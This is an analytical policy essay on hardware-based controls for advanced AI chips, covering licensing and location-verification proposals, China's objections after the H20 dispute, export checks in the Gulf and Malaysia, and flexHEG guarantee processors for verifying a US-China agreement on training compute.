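The Chip Security Act would let the government find out that a chip had been diverted, but the chip would keep working. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. Under that bill, each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

He has not published a text, and "connect" could mean several things. If an unlicensed chip couldn't join a network, its owner might still be able to run it alone, though it would be of little use for training large models. If the chip couldn't start at all, the plan would resemble the one Foster described to Reuters in May 2025, which would stop unlicensed chips from booting.

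Either version would come much closer to what Beijing alleged than anything in the Chip Security Act, because whoever issued the licences could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. A public law would make this a disclosed kill switch rather than a backdoor, but that would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer worried about losing access to its chips.

How much power the scheme gave Washington would depend on how the licences worked. A permanent licence, checked once at installation, would stop smugglers from using stolen chips but give the American government little control over a legitimate owner. If licences had to be renewed every month, the government could shut down a data centre within weeks. It would also matter whether the chip's maker or a government agency issued the licences, and what would happen to a hospital or bank if the licensing server failed.

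Foster would be asking Congress for something that the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored, avoids requiring. The Act's kill-switch clause governs only how to read the Act, so a later law could still require what Foster wants.

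## Whose consent hardware mechanisms need

Foster's proposed licences would give whoever issued them power over anyone running an advanced American chip. Most proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms are narrower and need the consent of different people.

An exporter may want to check that chips sold to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates stay there. The buyers and their governments have a say in this, but Beijing does not. Washington may want controls on the chips it allows into China, but Chinese buyers and regulators can refuse to import those chips. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying, so both would have to trust the mechanism. The H20 dispute was about chips sold to China, so it is only indirect evidence about exports elsewhere or a future agreement.

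### Checks on chips sold to other countries

Gulf companies accepted American conditions after the CAC's accusation. While waiting for export licences, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 promoted security measures that would provide "verifiable assurance against diversion", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. That was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

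In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington welcomed the decision as a sign of confidence between the two countries. The first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

The Gulf companies had little choice, though, since they could not legally buy these chips without a licence. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising the requirements, so they were evidently not public two months after the approvals. G42 and Humain may have accepted a tracking function in the chips, or they may have accepted only guards, audits and reports.

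Malaysia was willing to help but doubted how much it could do. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). He set up a task force to tighten the rules for data centres, but warned that "enforcement might sound easy, but it's not" (The Star, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*, 2025). In July he said Malaysia had found no evidence of large-scale smuggling and was asking the United States for help with its investigation (Free Malaysia Today, *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025).

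Zafrul made all these remarks before the CAC summoned Nvidia, so they can't show whether the accusation changed Malaysian opinion. In October 2025 the Office of Senator Cotton proposed encouraging cooperation by testing anti-diversion mechanisms in Malaysia and giving priority customs clearance to shipments of chips that had them.

A host government may find a function in the chip easier to accept than the alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive. Inspectors can also be fooled. American prosecutors allege that the Super Micro smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

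Another method is to pick chips at random and order their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. But a host government would have to let American diplomats demand private property from local companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate ping-based location verification as just as effective, and as non-invasive.

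The accusation against the H20 could still matter if a Chinese company offers a comparable chip without American conditions. These buyers might then refuse the tracking they accept now because only Nvidia sells what they need.

### Controls on chips sold to China

A simple location check would do little on a chip that Washington has licensed for use in China. A useful control would have to limit what the chip could do, or stop it from working if the owner broke the terms of the licence, and these are the functions Beijing has the most reason to refuse.

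*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new AI chips to prove their location before they will work. A company in Shanghai with such a chip would depend on whoever ran the landmark servers used to check its location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that their operator could in effect shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages.

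*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes remote disablement as politically speculative, on the grounds that it gives a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, power over everyone else's computing and that importing countries will resist. Better engineering alone would not remove this objection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and is the usual model for AI verification, works with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely.

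The H20 episode supports this prediction, but Beijing later let in some H200s even though the American terms required a tester in the United States to handle them first. Chinese officials may therefore tolerate arrangements they distrust when China can't replace the chip, though probably only until it can.

Durdu's *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary published by CGTN, was milder than most Chinese state media coverage. Durdu accepted that countries have legitimate reasons to control exports, but objected to putting surveillance inside the chip. She cited the trackers that American investigators hid in shipments, which Xinhua had condemned, as evidence that governments can enforce export rules without on-chip surveillance. Durdu was a doctoral student at China Foreign Affairs University, and CGTN noted that the views were her own, so the article is weak evidence of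 what Chinese officials would accept.

### How two rivals could verify an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of AI training runs. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the coalition would track AI chips and verify how they are used. The United Nations scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify.

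The difficulty is that neither government would want its rival to read its companies' code or copy their models. Petrie and colleagues propose a device they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, to prove facts about a computation without revealing the rest. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, called the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.
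2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction.
3. As the AI chip works, the guarantee processor records facts such as the number of operations that went into each result. It signs these records, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts, with its private key.
4. Guarantee processors on different chips combine their receipts into one signed statement, which the owner can show to the other government.
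5. If the parties want enforcement as well as evidence, the guarantee processor can block any operation that would break an agreed rule.

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. The total, 9 × 10²⁵, is within the limit. The device could sign a statement that the total was below 10²⁶ without giving the exact figure or revealing anything about the model.

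To show that the company had no second, larger model in training, the chips' owner would also have to account for all the computing they could have done. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours available each day. If receipts cover 23,900 of them, including idle time, only 100 remain for a secret project.

The device can't detect what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws and runs the same computation whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

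Estimates of how long this would take differ. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to deploy widely enough. On that estimate, a programme started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

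### Open designs, joint inspection and updates

In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that publishing a finished design would be enough to allay fears of a backdoor. They note that people have long suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards. Experts from rival states could instead design the device together and justify each choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to insert.

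If the rivals couldn't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. One side's enclosure could also sit inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

A factory could build something other than the intended design, so they want cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factories, and destructive tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and over 99% if 5,000 are altered. The chance is only 0.1% for a single altered device, which matters because one might be enough to steal a model. But someone who wanted to shut down a country's AI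 industry would have to alter thousands.

Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could send an altered batch to a chosen buyer. This would address Yuyuan Tantian's argument that a China-only model was a convenient target.

Control of updates matters as much as the original design, since new firmware could add a rule that the buyer never accepted. Petrie and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from the chip's owner controlling the rules alone to updates needing signatures from several states. In one version, the guarantee processor stops the chip if the owner doesn't install an update about every three months. A guaranteed minimum could soften this by always allowing some kinds of computing.

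Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only produces evidence, with no rules and no forced updates. A government could still punish an owner who refused to supply evidence, but it could not use the device to stop the chip. They think this version would probably come closest to protecting owners' privacy. They also think states might see binding rules inside their chips as a violation of sovereignty.

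### Checking without trusting the rival's chip

Governments could verify some things without any special function in the chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could begin immediately. They argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only four included on-chip verification, and four included kill switches.

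Another possibility is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text a finished model produces, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to monitor the cables but would not have to see any code.

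*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, describes a scheme that combines separate verification equipment, which would do only a few narrow tasks, with a data centre that both sides have checked. The data centre could run computations for both sides without exposing their secrets. The report concludes that such a scheme appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement, in which the shared centre re-runs part of the work a company has declared, but they call mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

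Separate equipment is easier to trust than a function built into a rival's chip. The host country could help build it, take samples apart and remove it if the agreement collapsed. A Chinese data centre that used Nvidia's chips would still depend on Nvidia's firmware, but if this worried the Chinese government, it could run its declared work on Huawei's chips instead.

Inspecting declared sites doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early inspections, which concentrated on particular facilities, missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones.

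Export controls make this problem worse. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips would be reluctant to declare them to an inspection body that included Americans, so an agreement might need an amnesty for chips that entered China illegally.

### How far the damage spreads

The pessimistic view is that the H20 episode has made all these mechanisms harder to introduce. The CAC acted on remarks about what was technically possible and a bill that Congress had not passed. If a proposal is enough to make a chip suspect, engineers can't remove the suspicion by building the final product well. Buyers in other countries can read the same proposals and may become suspicious too.

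The cooperative designs are also awkwardly tied to export enforcement. Petrie and colleagues describe a path in which American export rules first create demand for the technology, data centres in less trusted countries install it, and governments later adapt it for a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald similarly see export checks as a chance to test tools for future AI agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty that builds on the chip export controls and denies advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation.

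These proposals are practical because companies are more likely to pay for technology they already need. But a Chinese official could reasonably see them as a plan to turn American export enforcement into an international system, especially now that Nvidia requires some cloud companies to run its monitoring software, which used to be optional.

On the optimistic view, China's treatment of the H20 can't show how it would respond to a verification device, because Beijing had mixed motives and was already steering companies towards domestic chips. Chinese companies also kept ordering Nvidia's products after the accusation, and buyers in the Gulf competed for chips that came with conditions.

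Nobody offered China a reciprocal design or one it could inspect. The Chip Security Act would have let American officials check on foreign buyers but given China no right to check anything in the United States. Beijing would have received only the chip in return for accepting tracking. A reciprocal agreement would give it information about American AI development, which it can't buy from Nvidia.

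Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theory model to estimate when rivals would keep such an agreement. It would be stable if early detection kept a cheater's chance of winning the AI race at 75% or less, both sides put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and neither side thought winning was more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the existing balance of power.

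A rough calculation puts these numbers close to the boundary between keeping the agreement and cheating. If keeping it is worth 1, and losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0, then cheating is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01. Slightly faster detection or slightly more fear of catastrophe would therefore favour keeping the agreement. The H20 dispute doesn't show how either government would judge these risks.

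Some Chinese scientists support cooperation on AI in general. Petrie and colleagues quote a joint statement from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement compared the need for coordination on AI to the efforts that helped avert nuclear war. The quoted passage doesn't mention chips, and it is much easier to agree that verification is desirable than to agree to put a particular device in a data centre.

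The optimistic view is convincing for sales to third countries, where buyers' behaviour gives little sign of harm. It is much weaker for controls on chips sold to China, because the episode showed that Beijing can hold back purchases without proving anything is wrong with the chip. The episode probably harms the prospects for a future agreement mainly if that agreement is meant to grow out of export enforcement. It gives Beijing much less reason to reject inspectors or jointly built equipment, provided American facilities accept the same checks.

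### Which design changes would help

| Design change | Worry it addresses | Worry that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the function publicly | Secret tracking | Dependence on a foreign supplier |
| Producing evidence without enforcing rules | A disclosed kill switch | A later update that adds one |
| Using landmark servers from several countries | One government withholding or faking replies | Disclosure of the chip's rough location |
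| Opening the design and testing random samples | A function hidden in the guarantee processor | A function hidden in the AI chip |
| Requiring several states to sign updates | A change imposed by Washington alone | A veto on urgent security repairs |
| Using separate monitoring equipment | Reliance on a rival's chip for evidence | Spying by inspectors or their equipment |

Even if the guarantee processor's design were published, the AI chip beside it could still be a proprietary Nvidia product. The guarantee processor handles all the incoming data, so it should be able to stop an outside command from reaching a hidden switch in the AI chip, but it could not stop a timer already inside that chip.

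Using a guarantee processor from each side would protect against false evidence. But if the device locks whenever the two processors disagree, each government would also have a kill switch, because it could lock the device by making its own processor give wrong answers. A safer version would let the chip keep running and withhold the signed statement, which would alert the other government without stopping anyone's work.

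None of these changes would remove China's commercial reasons for preferring its own chips. An official who wants to build up Huawei could object to an open, well-tested American device as easily as to a closed one. But better designs would make claims about backdoors easier to check and harder to sustain without evidence.

Reciprocity would help most with the complaint about American control, but it would also need Washington's consent. American data centres would have to admit Chinese inspectors or install equipment that China helped build. Britain gave up on Huawei's network equipment after about a decade of inspections, and many members of Congress would probably be at least as suspicious of Chinese hardware next to the most advanced American AI models.

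A small trial would require less of both governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that even a few prototype devices could be useful, for example in testing an AI model in a way that both countries could verify. The countries could run such a test on chips bought for the purpose and let each other's engineers take some of them apart, without putting the devices in any working data centre.
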